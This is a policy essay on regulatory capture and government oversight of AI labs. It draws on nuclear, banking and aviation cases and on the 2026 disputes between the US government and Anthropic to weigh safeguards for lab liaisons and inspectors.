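GAO's *Nuclear Regulation* (2004) examined why Nuclear Regulatory Commission inspectors missed the corrosion of a reactor lid at a plant owned by FirstEnergy. The inspectors had seen acid deposits on the lid and air monitors clogged with the same material, but did not know that these could signal serious damage. They therefore did not fully report their observations to colleagues who might have understood them. The Commission also rated FirstEnergy a "good performer" during the years when the corrosion was probably spreading, so it sent fewer inspectors and asked fewer questions.

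The inspectors' mistake looks more like ignorance than capture, but a separate decision at headquarters looks worse. The Commission had asked plants at risk of cracked tubes to inspect them by 31 December 2001 or explain why they could safely wait. FirstEnergy wanted to wait until its planned refuelling shutdown at the end of March. It told the Commission that stopping earlier could be costly and cause power shortages in Ohio, according to CBS News' *Feds Let Suspect Nuke Plant Run*. Commission staff drafted a shutdown order, but then agreed to let the plant run until 16 February.

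The Commission's inspector general concluded that the staff had allowed the delay "in large part" to spare the owner money. He also thought the staff had come to want absolute proof of danger before closing a plant. The Commission's chairman, Richard Meserve (2003), called most of the findings "unjustified, unfair, and misleading". He pointed out that the relevant experts had unanimously agreed to the short delay, and that the cracks proved to be within the range they had predicted. Nobody at headquarters knew about the hole in the lid when they decided. Meserve accepted only that the staff should have recorded their reasons sooner and made sure that both sides understood the plant's extra precautions in detail.

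Although Meserve has a fair point about hindsight, GAO's consultants found that the risk estimate behind the decision was flawed and too low, and that even this estimate exceeded the level of risk the agency generally accepted. The Commission had no guidance written for shutdown decisions, so its staff used guidance meant for licence changes and did not always follow it. A regulator without suitable guidance has little basis for refusing a company that argues for more time, and an AI inspector with no licence to enforce would have even less.

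### The New York Fed and Goldman Sachs

The Federal Reserve Bank of New York supervises some of the largest American banks and has long kept staff on their premises. After the financial crisis, its president asked David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia University, to find out why the supervisors had not done more to prevent it. In 2009 Beim interviewed about two dozen people there, who described a culture in which staff deferred to the banks, sought consensus and feared contradicting their superiors. One recalled seeing capture set in within three weeks of starting the job.

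Beim urged the Fed to hire experts who would speak up. Carmen Segarra, a lawyer who joined in October 2011 to examine Goldman Sachs, concluded that the bank lacked a proper firm-wide policy on conflicts of interest. She said her superiors pressed her to change this finding. The Fed dismissed her in May 2012 and denied that her findings were the reason. Goldman said it had such a policy. A judge threw out her lawsuit in 2014 without deciding who was right about the bank.

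Segarra had secretly recorded about 46 hours of conversation, and the news organisation ProPublica and the radio programme *This American Life* published excerpts in September 2014. In one excerpt, supervisors discussed a transaction between Goldman and the Spanish bank Santander that a senior official considered "legal but shady". They had asked Goldman about it rather gently, and afterwards one of them worried that pressing harder might discourage the bank from disclosing such things.

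That worry matters for voluntary arrangements with AI labs, because a liaison would depend on the lab's goodwill. Fed staff behaved as if they depended on Goldman's goodwill even though they had the legal power to demand its records. The recordings come from one examiner who was in dispute with her employer, but they fit what Beim's interviewees had told him two years before she arrived.

### Boeing and the 737 MAX

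The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) goes further and authorises selected Boeing employees to approve parts of a new aircraft on its behalf, because it lacks the staff to check everything. About 45 FAA staff oversaw the roughly 1,500 Boeing employees in this programme. By late 2016 the FAA had delegated 79 of the 737 MAX's 91 certification plans to Boeing.

The Boeing 737 MAX had new software, MCAS, that could push the aircraft's nose down based on a single sensor's reading. During development, Boeing raised the limit on how far the software could move the tail surface at a time from 0.6 degrees to 2.5. Key FAA engineers did not learn of this change. Faulty readings set off the software on two flights, in October 2018 and March 2019, and both planes crashed, killing 346 people. Between the two accidents, FAA analysts estimated that without a fix the fleet might suffer about 15 more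 crashes over its lifetime. The agency let the MAX keep flying while Boeing worked on a fix.

The House transportation committee reported in September 2020 that Boeing employees acting for the FAA had failed to pass on important information, and that FAA managers had sometimes sided with Boeing against their own specialists. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of the respondents who did this work said they had felt undue pressure, and 29% said they worried about the consequences of reporting it.

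The accord that the labs signed in September 2026 gives companies an even larger share of the checking. Trump asked them for "tremendous self-policing", and the Associated Press noted that his administration had not explained how it would monitor them. Logan Koepke of Upturn, a civil rights and technology nonprofit, asked what role government testing would play once the companies ran their own evaluations and hired outside firms. In Boeing's case, the FAA still had its own specialists, but they could object only to what reached them.

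### Studies of supervisors

Famous failures are a biased sample, because people rarely investigate inspectors who do their jobs well. A few researchers have found ways to compare supervisors more systematically.

Federal and state examiners take turns examining some American banks, on a schedule fixed by law. In 2014, Sumit Agarwal and colleagues used this schedule to compare how the two groups rated the same banks. Federal examiners lowered ratings almost twice as often, and the state examiners' leniency was linked to more bank failures. The study found no sign that hopes of a banking job explained the difference. State examiners seemed to give more weight to the local economy and, to some extent, had fewer resources. This suggests that closeness to a region can make examiners more lenient even without the prospect of a job.

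Patent examiners seem to respond to job prospects. Haris Tabakovic and Thomas Wollmann found in 2018 that examiners granted more patents to firms that later hired them, and that these patents were of lower quality. By contrast, Ed deHaan and colleagues reported in 2015 that Securities and Exchange Commission lawyers who later joined law firms defending companies had, on the whole, enforced the law more aggressively, perhaps to show off their ability. Job prospects might make an AI inspector either more lenient or more aggressive. Finding a subtle flaw in a model would impress a future employer, but persuading the government to block its release might not.

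Research on rotation comes mostly from accounting. When Chinese rules forced the partner in charge of a company's audit to step aside, Clive Lennox and colleagues found that auditors corrected more errors in the departing partner's last year and the successor's first. The departing partner expected someone to check the work, and the successor brought a new perspective. Auditors check accounts against detailed standards, so the benefit may be smaller at a lab, where a newcomer would first have to learn how the systems work.

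### Officials who moved to the labs

Officials' moves into AI companies are easy to document. Revolving Door Project's *Tracking the Revolving Door Between AI and Former Biden Officials* (2026) had identified 98 senior Biden officials in the industry by 3 August. Nine days later, the group's *What the AI Industry Gains from Hiring Former Biden Officials* (2026) put the total above 100, including 22 at OpenAI, 14 at Anthropic and nine at Meta. The group campaigns against such moves. Its count covers chipmakers, investors and lobbying firms as well as labs, but leaves out Republicans, whom the labs have also been hiring.

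| Person | Earlier government role | Position at the lab |
|---|---|---|
| Elizabeth Kelly | First director of the US AI Safety Institute, now CAISI | Head of Beneficial Deployments, Anthropic |
| Ben Buchanan | President Biden's special adviser on AI | Adviser, Anthropic |
| Joel Meyer | Senior posts at Homeland Security under Biden | Federal civilian business, Anthropic |
| Chris Liddell | Deputy chief of staff in Trump's first term | Board member, Anthropic |
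| Dean Ball | Helped shape the second Trump administration's early AI policy | Head of the Strategic Futures team, OpenAI |
| Katrina Mulligan | Senior Pentagon official under Biden | National security partnerships, OpenAI |
| Sasha Baker | Pentagon and National Security Council under Biden | National security policy, OpenAI |

Kelly's case is the closest to that of an inspector joining a company she had inspected. She ran the institute when it reached its first testing agreements, with OpenAI and Anthropic, and left in February 2025 (Insurance Journal, 2025). The Daily Beast reports that she joined Anthropic the following month. Concordia's *Elizabeth Kelly* describes her job there as making sure that AI benefits humanity, which isn't lobbying. There is no evidence that she was lenient with Anthropic, and the institute also signed an agreement with OpenAI, Anthropic's main rival. Even so,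 staff under later directors may take the first director's move as a sign that they could work for a lab too.

Anthropic (2026) announced Liddell's appointment in February, and Axios' *AI scholar Dean Ball says he's heading to OpenAI* (2026) reported Ball's. These appointments raise a different concern because both men know how a Republican White House makes decisions and whom to call there, though neither inspected labs. Ball will work on OpenAI's governance as well as its policy positions, and he has often criticised the industry and the government in public, so OpenAI may also be gaining some candour.

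AI labs influence government through lobbying as well as personnel. According to the Revolving Door Project, Anthropic spent $3.53 million on federal lobbying in the first half of 2026 and OpenAI spent $2.22 million. At that rate, the two companies together will spend more on lobbying this year than CAISI's $10 million budget.

Hiring from AI labs into government is also difficult. Collin Burns, for example, was removed from CAISI over his links to Anthropic. Excluding everyone with such links would remove a possible source of bias, but it would also exclude many of the people who understand frontier models. Sacks and Sriram Krishnan, the two senior White House advisers at the start of Trump's second term, came from technology investment, a background the Associated Press contrasted with the technical evaluation of models.

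### CAISI moves closer to the White House

The pressure on CAISI in 2026 came mainly from the Trump administration. In June, Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that administration officials had told the centre to pause public reports on its model reviews while agencies carried out Trump's executive order. The agencies finished the testing framework in August, but the centre was still publishing nothing in November.

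Its chain of command had already shifted by then. In April, according to an account CNA relayed in October, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick invited two White House officials to help run the centre: Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director. The three CAISI officials due to move to the White House were to report to them, and the Associated Press's sources also described informal reporting to the White House.

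In November the White House replaced Cairncross. A Wall Street Journal report, republished by Hindustan Times as *White House Replaces Cybersecurity Official After Tech Outages*, says he had clashed with colleagues and technology executives over how to increase oversight of leading models without burdensome rules. A person familiar with the change said Trump supported the dismissal because Cairncross lacked the credentials for the job. Jay Clayton, the intelligence director and head of the Super Intelligence Force, is now acting national cyber director, according to MeriTalk's *Clayton Tapped as Acting National Cyber Director as Davies Awaits Senate Confirmation*. If the October plan went ahead, CAISI's senior staff now report partly to Clayton.

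Officials could defend much of this, because an office can stop a dangerous release only if someone in the White House listens to it, and Clayton can get a response there. But an informal reporting line leaves no record of who asked for what. If an official suggested softening a finding about a favoured company, or hardening one about a company out of favour, nobody could tell from the finished report, which at present only insiders read. The Associated Press compared this with car safety, where federal testers publish their crash data, so others can check whether a manufacturer deserved its rating.

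Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal policy institute, told the Associated Press that Clayton's role frames model safety as a national security matter that requires executive discretion and secrecy. He thinks this framing overshadows risks to consumers, privacy and civil rights. Secrecy would also protect the decision-makers from criticism, whichever side they favoured.

### Which safeguards would have helped

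Rotation limits friendships between inspectors and the people they inspect, and nuclear inspectors already move on after at most seven years. It would not have helped at Davis-Besse, where the inspectors lacked knowledge rather than independence, and a newcomer would have known even less about the plant. It also does not affect decisions made at headquarters. Because a lab's methods change quickly, two or three years might be a sensible limit for its inspectors, with a few months' overlap so that the departing inspector can explain what looked odd.

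**Cooling-off periods** are meant to keep officials from favoring a company because they hope to work there. Under federal law, a senior bank examiner must wait one year before working for a bank he or she recently supervised. Other officials face limits on contacting their old agency but can usually take the job, so Kelly could join Anthropic within weeks. Joseph Kalmenovitz and colleagues found evidence that officials value this freedom. Some regulators kept their salaries just below the level at which post-employment restrictions apply, and those who did issued fewer and less costly rules. For AI inspectors, a ban of a year or two on joining the lab they inspected seems reasonable. A ban on joining any lab would cover almost every employer in their field, and the government would struggle to recruit inspectors unless it paid them during the wait.

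A lab would find it harder to charm or mislead two inspectors at a site than one. But Segarra's fellow examiners at Goldman attended the same meetings, disagreed with her and reported to the same superiors. A second inspector helps most when the two have different training and report to different people. At Davis-Besse, a corrosion specialist who visited twice a year might have helped more than another generalist on site.

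**Reports to Congress** let people outside the agency examine its decisions. GAO, which works for Congress, could read the Commission's internal emails about Davis-Besse, and the House committee obtained Boeing's records, but both reported only after the damage. An annual report would be more useful if it had to list every case in which managers overruled an inspector, because the most troubling decisions in all three industries came when managers did this. Members could then follow up while a model was still in testing.

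Mixed teams of government inspectors and outside evaluators would let each side contradict the other. How the outsiders are paid matters a great deal. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories used to choose and pay the auditors who measured their pollution. Esther Duflo and colleagues arranged for some auditors to be assigned at random, paid from a central fund and checked by a second team. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the standard, and the factories cut their pollution. Anthropic's direct payments to Accenture resemble the old arrangement, while METR, which has refused such dependence before, is closer to the new one. Even independent evaluators come from the same small circle as the labs' safety staff, so a central fund cannot remove the assumptions they share.

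**Publication** was the most effective safeguard in the nuclear, banking and aviation cases. Meserve had to answer the inspector general point by point because the public could read both sides, and engineers anywhere could judge whether the delay had been reasonable. Secrecy weakens this safeguard. Outsiders cannot check a decision against classified evidence or rules, and companies cannot see when officials treat a competitor more leniently. Insiders who object have few lawful places to take their objections. If Segarra's recordings had contained classified information, broadcasting them could have sent her to prison.

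Agencies could keep the dangerous details secret and still publish a good deal. The government could name the labs that submitted models, give the dates and outcomes, and state whether officials accepted the testers' recommendations. It could release the reasoning after a fixed period, as the test questions went out of date. A panel of cleared academics who take no money from labs could compare decisions with the records that stay classified. The panel would depend on the government for access, much as METR depends on Anthropic.

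### The absent regulator

Supporters of inspection can reply that a regulator who stays away is easier to mislead, and the cases largely support them. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission sent fewer inspectors to Davis-Besse because it trusted the owner. The FAA missed the change to MCAS after handing most of the checking to Boeing. An agency that only receives documents knows only what the company chose to write down, and its staff can still hope for jobs at the company or give in to a minister.

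Radhakrishnan Gopalan, Ankit Kalda and Asaf Manela studied what happened to American banks when a federal regulator closed its local offices. The banks supervised from those offices paid out more cash, borrowed more and became more likely to fail than similar banks nearby. Local supervisors may well have been friendlier with bankers than distant supervisors were, but the information they gained by being close mattered more.

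An on-site government inspector might achieve less at a lab than at a bank, because banks report standard figures and examiners know what a bad loan looks like. After an accident, a lab could also defend itself in court by saying that the inspector had attended its meetings and raised no objection. Lawmakers who create the post could rule out that defence by specifying that an inspector's silence never counts as approval.

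## Drawing the labs into the security state

Civil-liberties groups fear that the government will gain control of the labs through arrangements meant only for exchanging information. This would be the reverse of regulatory capture, in which a lab wins over its overseers. A lab that hosts a liaison, obtains clearances for some of its staff and attends classified briefings gains several new ties to the security state, which includes the military, intelligence and law-enforcement agencies and the secrecy rules and contracts that bind companies to them.

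The fear combines five separate claims:

- Agencies would use liaisons to ask for users' data.
- Secrecy would swallow safety research and silence dissent.
- Officials would use contracts and clearances to make labs obey.
- Foreign staff and allied governments would lose access to models.
- Decisions about AI would move from public debate into classified rooms.

Clashes between the government and the labs in 2026 provide evidence on most of these claims, but hardly any of it involves a liaison.

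### Contracts and clearances as leverage

Anthropic had unusually close ties to the Pentagon before the two fell out. Defence and intelligence agencies had used its model Claude since 2024, according to the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. After an 18-month review, the Pentagon's vetting agency gave the company a Top Secret facility clearance. In July 2025 Anthropic won a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Throughout this period, its terms of use barred the Pentagon from using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous warfare. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing these limits and could not see what the Pentagon asked the model.

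In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses" of Claude. The company gave up most of its restrictions but kept two. On 24 February 2026 the Secretary of War, Pete Hegseth, gave its executives three days to agree. If they refused, he would designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers who might sabotage military systems. Or he might use the Defense Production Act to compel the company to provide Claude without the restrictions. The threats contradict each other, since the first treats Anthropic as a danger to national security and the second treats it as essential.

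Dario Amodei refused in a public statement on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic. He signed the formal designation on 3 March. On 4 March his under secretary, Emil Michael, emailed Amodei a new draft contract and wrote that the two sides were "very close".

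The damage spread beyond the Pentagon. More than 100 business customers contacted Anthropic with doubts about working with it. The National Nuclear Security Administration, whose specialists had helped Anthropic build its nuclear classifier, told its teams to pause work that used Anthropic's models and sent the company stop-work orders. If those orders covered testing Claude for nuclear risks, a dispute over military contracts interrupted one of the few working safety partnerships between a lab and the government. A judge blocked the measures on 26 March.

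Hegseth had relied on two different laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts, which reached opposite results.

| | District court, California | Appeals court, Washington |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Section 3252, dating from 2010 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Who poses the risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| Must the supplier have a hostile motive? | Yes | No |
| Why the Pentagon acted | Mainly to punish public criticism | Because of the contract dispute |
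| Result | Unlawful, 27 August | Lawful, by two votes to one, 25 September |

In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its speech and had denied it a hearing before acting. The Pentagon had justified its action in a four-page memo, based partly on the idea that Anthropic could tamper with Claude during a military operation. By the time of the ruling, nobody disputed that the company lacked the access to do this.

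The Washington court relied on the broader wording of the 2018 act, which covers anyone who might "manipulate" a product. It held that Anthropic does this when it trains Claude to refuse certain tasks. Every frontier lab trains its models to refuse some requests. According to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), the judges had "no reason to doubt" that the company's intentions were noble but considered its motives irrelevant. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* (2026) warns that on this reading the government could designate an ordinary software supplier because it can push updates or cut off a customer who does not pay. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson similarly argued in her dissent that any contractor that enforced restrictions the government disliked could become a "supply chain risk".

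The ruling lets the Pentagon remove Claude from its systems and stop contractors using it in their work for the department, but it does not ban Anthropic from the rest of the government. Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case on 13 October, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Foretek (2026), in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, reported that the government opposed the request on 18 November. The court had not decided by 20 November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the court to grant the rehearing because it has reversed three major pro-executive rulings since 2018.

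The Pentagon has a serious argument for buying from another supplier, but that argument does not explain why companies with no military role for Claude should have had to stop using it. *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026), written for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to Trump, says the California decision underrates the uncertainty that arises when an essential supplier keeps control over lawful military uses of its technology. An army cannot easily plan around a model that may refuse an order. Lin said the Pentagon was free to buy from someone else, and Amodei had repeatedly offered to help it do so.

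Hegseth met Anthropic's executives in person and got his leverage from procurement law, not from a liaison or a clearance. The government had granted Anthropic a Top Secret clearance while the disputed restrictions were in force, but the clearance did not protect the company. It made Anthropic more vulnerable by opening up classified work that the Pentagon could then take away. However, a ban like the one Hegseth announced could hurt even a lab with no government contracts, because so many of its potential customers are military contractors.

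NSPM-11 has since made part of this leverage permanent. Klare (2026) reports in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* that the memorandum provides for ending contracts with technology suppliers whose conduct repeatedly conflicts with the administration's policy, and he links this clause to the Anthropic dispute. The clause applies whether or not a company hosts a liaison or holds a clearance. But the same memorandum offers threat intelligence to "willing" companies, so a lab deciding whether to take part also has to consider its government contracts.

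Much of the pressure on labs is informal. Anton Leicht writes in *Locked Down* that the administration stopped Anthropic from giving more organisations access to its Mythos model and told OpenAI to hold back its GPT-5.6 models for a while, although no law required either company to obey. Labs comply because they fear something worse. The executive order of 2 June gives officials another option. If the NSA has a model for 30 days before release, its staff can delay the launch by taking longer over their tests, without forbidding it.

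A liaison could do harm here, because an official who talks to a lab every day could pass on such requests by telephone, leaving outsiders no record to examine. Lin could judge Hegseth's motives because he had posted them on social media.

### Foreign staff and allied governments

The government used a different power on 12 June, when it forced Anthropic to withdraw Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent the company an export-control directive to suspend access for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, an analysis by the London defence think tank RUSI, notes that the letter came three days after Anthropic launched Fable 5. Anthropic switched off both models for everyone, because it would otherwise have had to establish every customer's nationality and bar some of the engineers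 who had worked on the models from using them.

Anthropic regained access on 30 June. According to Leicht, the administration agreed to Fable 5's release only after agonising rounds of negotiation in which the company explained and demonstrated the classifiers that block dangerous requests.

The directive divided a lab's staff by citizenship, as clearance rules do, although it did not require a clearance. A citizen with no clearance could have kept working on Mythos, while a permanent resident with ten years at the company could not. If labs come to rely on cleared staff for their most sensitive work, this division will become routine. Managers would gradually give the important projects to people whom a similar directive could not remove, and that would be much harder to reverse than an 18-day suspension.

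In June, US allies learned that Washington could cut off a frontier model overnight. RUSI expects European governments to push harder for models of their own, and reports that British companies, including the arms manufacturer BAE Systems, have announced a project to build one. RUSI also expects poorer countries to rely more on freely downloadable models, many of them Chinese. Singapore's national AI programme already builds on Qwen, a family of models from the Chinese company Alibaba. If American restrictions led other countries to adopt Chinese models, US agencies would learn less about how people misuse AI, because they have no voluntary agreements with Chinese labs.

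US officials also reportedly asked labs to keep new models from British testers. Britain's AI Security Institute might find flaws that American testers miss. A lack of clearances cannot explain the request, because British officials routinely read American secrets under Five Eyes. A US liaison at a lab would not help preserve British access, since the liaison answers to Washington and would be expected to carry out such a request.

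### Users' data

No public evidence from 2026 shows an agency using a liaison to obtain users' conversations. But the best-documented American precedent shows that such cooperation can stay hidden for a long time.

During the Second World War, military censors could read telegrams entering and leaving the United States. In August 1945 the Army's code-breakers asked three telegraph companies, Western Union, RCA and ITT, to keep supplying the telegrams. The companies' lawyers doubted that this was legal in peacetime. Executives went ahead after officials encouraged them, and in 1947 the defence secretary, James Forrestal, assured them, at their request, that the government would not prosecute them. The NSA inherited the programme, called SHAMROCK, in 1952 and ran it until May 1975. The companies received no money for it.

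A Senate committee chaired by Frank Church investigated SHAMROCK in 1975 and found that its purpose had drifted. At first the government mainly wanted the encrypted telegrams of foreign governments. In the 1960s the telegraph companies began storing messages on magnetic tape, which the NSA could search by computer for names. Other agencies supplied lists that included American opponents of the Vietnam War. By the programme's last years, NSA analysts were selecting about 150,000 telegrams a month for review.

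No court had approved any of this, and Congress had not known about it. The companies had worried about the law in 1945, but the committee found that they apparently never asked for assurances that the NSA was using only foreign targets' messages. Couriers routinely picked up the material. The important change was in how the NSA processed the tapes after the companies had handed them over, so the people who might have objected never had occasion to. Congress responded in 1978 with a law that set up a special court to authorise surveillance for foreign intelligence.

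A liaison at an AI lab could start a similar drift. An agency might ask whether any user has asked about a certain pathogen technique. The lab says yes, then supplies the number of accounts, their countries and eventually the users' names. Each request is reasonable if the danger is real. People also tell chatbots far more than they put in telegrams, and an agency could use a language model to search millions of conversations by meaning rather than by name.

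The government does not need a liaison to seek user data. The FBI can already demand basic customer records from communications companies without asking a judge, and can usually forbid the company to tell anyone, though it is unsettled whether that power covers chatbots. A liaison makes it easier to ask informally. A formal demand goes to a company's lawyers, who can challenge it, while a question from a familiar official may go to an engineer who wants to be helpful. Labs can reduce this risk by allowing liaisons to request user data only in writing through the legal department, and by publishing how many requests they receive.

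### Secrecy, research and dissent

A classified briefing creates lifelong duties for those who attend it. If labs clear only a few staff, as most proposals suggest, those duties will not directly bind most safety researchers. In 2026 the government used other means to discourage people from speaking.

Lin concluded that officials had punished Anthropic to make a public example of it. In briefs to her court, 38 people working on AI said the punishment would discourage professional debate about the technology's risks, and trade associations reported that their members feared similar treatment. These groups had reason to support Anthropic, but the Pentagon's memo partly supports their worry, since it listed the company's dealings with the press as a reason to distrust it.

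The same memo shows how officials can use a casual conversation. Its complaint that Anthropic's leaders had questioned the use of their technology in an active military operation turned out to rest on a remark by an unnamed Anthropic executive to a software company that worked for the Pentagon. It is unclear from the record whether the executive was asking about reliability or ethics. Before the designation, Amodei had told the Pentagon that the company had no objection to that use. A liaison would hear many such remarks each week. If engineers learned that one of them could end up in a risk assessment, they would stop thinking aloud in front of the liaison, and the government would lose the early, uncertain observations that make a liaison useful.

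Being open about safety training can also hurt a lab. The Washington court noted Anthropic's own admission that it builds restrictions into Claude. Labs publish such information so that outsiders can check their safety work. After the September ruling, a lawyer might advise a lab with military contracts to describe its training in less detail.

There is more direct evidence on the government's side that safety research is becoming secret. CAISI stopped publishing its findings in 2026. RUSI observes that Britain and the United States have both dropped the word "safety" from the names of their AI safety institutes, and that some independent evaluators have begun to lean towards national-security work. Leicht fears a self-reinforcing process in which officials classify important information, intelligence agencies can then argue that only they know enough to act on it, and nobody outside can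 check the argument without seeing the secrets. He points out that METR and Redwood Research were given the job of evaluating what went wrong in OpenAI's summer incident, and thinks many people would have felt much worse if an intelligence agency had been given it instead.

None of this required a clearance. But clearances could add to the problem if a lab's best-informed safety researchers held them, because those researchers would then have the least freedom to describe the danger. A lab should therefore avoid clearing all the senior members of a safety team.

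### From public debate to classified rooms

On 4 October Trump appointed Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, to lead the new Super Intelligence Force. DiMolfetta (2026) observed in *US spy chief tapped as White House AI czar* that the appointment has the head of the intelligence agencies leading broad discussions of domestic technology and economic policy. Clayton is not a typical intelligence chief, however. He previously headed the Securities and Exchange Commission and served as a federal prosecutor in New York, and the Senate confirmed him to the intelligence post only in July.

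According to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026), the other members include Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, and Scott Kupor, who runs the government's human resources agency. Emil Michael, who wrote the Pentagon's memo against Anthropic, is also a member. The group reports to Trump and his chief of staff. It has 120 days to make recommendations, so they are due around the start of February 2027.

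According to the announcement, the Force is to consult consumers, public interest groups and religious organisations as well as companies. *The Task Force Is Real* (thewhiterabbitreport, 2026), a personal newsletter, relays a Politico report that the charter covers civil liberties, cybersecurity, model standards and overregulation, and allows for an extension. By February, Democrats will control both chambers of the new Congress, whose committees can ask Clayton to testify. Liaisons and clearances played no part in creating the Force, but any liaison programme that the intelligence director helped to run under NSPM-11 would now report to the person who shapes overall AI policy.

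The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil-liberties group, objects to the rules that the security agencies themselves must follow. Its *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) notes that NSPM-11 replaced a Biden memorandum whose accompanying framework prohibited some uses of AI, identified others that needed extra scrutiny, and set minimum practices for managing risk. NSPM-11 has no equivalent. It also refers to the privacy and civil liberties of "American citizens", although the Constitution also protects non-citizens living in the United States.

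Klare sees the same memorandum as a move towards caution, because it requires testing and bans unauthorised or unlawful surveillance of citizens. The two readings are compatible, because a ban on unlawful surveillance forbids only what the law already forbids, and Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon was about surveillance that might be lawful. The company argued that existing law was not written for what AI now makes possible. A published framework would help the public debate whether agencies should conduct such surveillance even if it is lawful.

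Government access to AI models need not be secret, even if some of the test questions are. RUSI points out that a published statute lets the EU's AI Office demand information about general-purpose models and evaluate them. A European company therefore knows in advance what officials may ask for and has a law to cite if they go too far. American access under the June order, by contrast, depends on a classified threshold.

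### Control by steps

Some researchers predict "soft nationalization". They think the government is unlikely to take ownership of the labs, because doing so would meet enormous legal and political resistance, cost a great deal and slow American research. They argue that it can get nearly everything it wants from smaller measures, such as monitoring, rules about customers, licences for training runs and seats on company boards. Officials would adopt these one at a time, as each seemed necessary, until regulation and nationalisation became hard to tell apart. Permanent government liaisons are among the milder measures the researchers list.

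Leicht similarly expects that restrictions will usually begin as gross overreach, shrink after an outcry and then remain in a weaker form. He also notes that Anthropic, as the leading lab, is an awkward leader for resistance because it takes the security risks more seriously than most of its natural allies do.

Events in 2026 partly fit this prediction. The government withdrew its June directive, but Leicht doubts that any sensible developer will now release a frontier model without asking the government first. However, a court struck down Hegseth's ban on all dealings with Anthropic, and Trump's June order expressly rules out compulsory licences for new models. The theory is also hard to disprove, since its supporters can count almost any government action as another step toward the outcome it predicts.

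In 2026 the government threatened to compel production, banned contractors and issued an export directive, all without first placing a liaison in any lab. This order of events suggests that liaisons are not a first step that makes harsher measures easier to take. A lab that refuses a liaison to avoid being drawn in would therefore lose some warning and gain little protection.

Leicht's remedies would distribute power more widely:

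- Civilian agencies would keep a role in AI policy, so that Congress could still oversee it.
- An independent body with subpoena powers would investigate AI incidents, as the National Transportation Safety Board does for air crashes.
- Whistleblowers would receive protection, including those who work on defence projects at the labs.
- Outside evaluators would become better at testing models than the NSA, which would weaken the case for moving all the work into secret agencies.
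- Congress would quickly pass basic legislation, preferably the FRONTIER Act proposed by Representatives Trahan and Obernolte.

A liaison programme could coexist with all of these. It would be safest if a civilian agency ran it and Congress received regular reports on what the liaisons had asked for.

### Would a formal channel have prevented the 2026 disputes?

Rebecca Hersman proposed her AI Threat Fusion Center partly because she thought a permanent channel would prevent improvised coercion. If officials and engineers regularly examined the same evidence, the government would be less likely to learn of a problem late and use whatever power was most readily available. The June withdrawal partly supports her argument. It began with a disagreement over how serious a jailbreak was and ended after Anthropic showed officials how its safeguards worked. With a permanent channel, that demonstration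 might have taken place before the launch.

Anthropic and the government were already talking. Anthropic had briefed senior officials at several agencies before it released Mythos outside the company. In April Amodei had discussions with the White House that the court record describes as productive, and the NSA reportedly began to use the model. But the two sides lacked an agreed way to measure how severe a jailbreak is. RUSI reports that the White House and Anthropic were working on one after the G7 summit in June. A center that set this standard in advance would have been more useful than one that only held meetings.

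A channel would have done even less to prevent the Pentagon dispute. Amodei and Michael exchanged courteous emails and draft contract terms for three months and understood each other's positions well. They disagreed about who should decide how the military uses a commercial model, and sharing evidence would not have settled that.

Hersman's firewall is meant to stop the government from punishing a lab with information the lab shares with the center. It would not have covered the contract negotiations, public statements and one second-hand remark on which the Pentagon based its 2026 case against Anthropic. The June directive is closer to the kind of action she has in mind, but officials could have described it as protective rather than punitive.

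Her limits on data would probably work better. Labs would send the center no logs that identify users, so an analyst who noticed a pattern would have to go to another agency to get names. The SHAMROCK companies, by contrast, handed over everything and trusted the recipient to look only at what it needed. However, the limits apply only to the center, and the agencies around it are starting to work more closely together. National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026) describes a Justice Department group, announced on 5 November, that organises criminal and civil cases involving AI. The group includes the FBI and is the department's main contact with Clayton's Force.

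Writing in July, Hersman wanted the center kept apart from domestic policing and foreign intelligence collection. That was before Clayton came to lead the intelligence agencies and the Super Intelligence Force while also acting as National Cyber Director. Written rules would still restrict what the center's staff could pass on, but Clayton would have a role on both sides of that separation.

The firewall would therefore need to be a statute that a company could enforce in court, since a later administration can easily rewrite an executive policy. It would also need precise wording. Anthropic won in California because Section 3252 refers to an adversary, and lost in Washington because the 2018 act uses the word "manipulate". A law that forbade "punitive" use of shared information without defining the term would lead to the same kind of dispute. The statute could instead list the actions that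 officials may not take because of a lab's reports, such as ending a contract, suspending a clearance or restricting exports, and specify the emergency exceptions.
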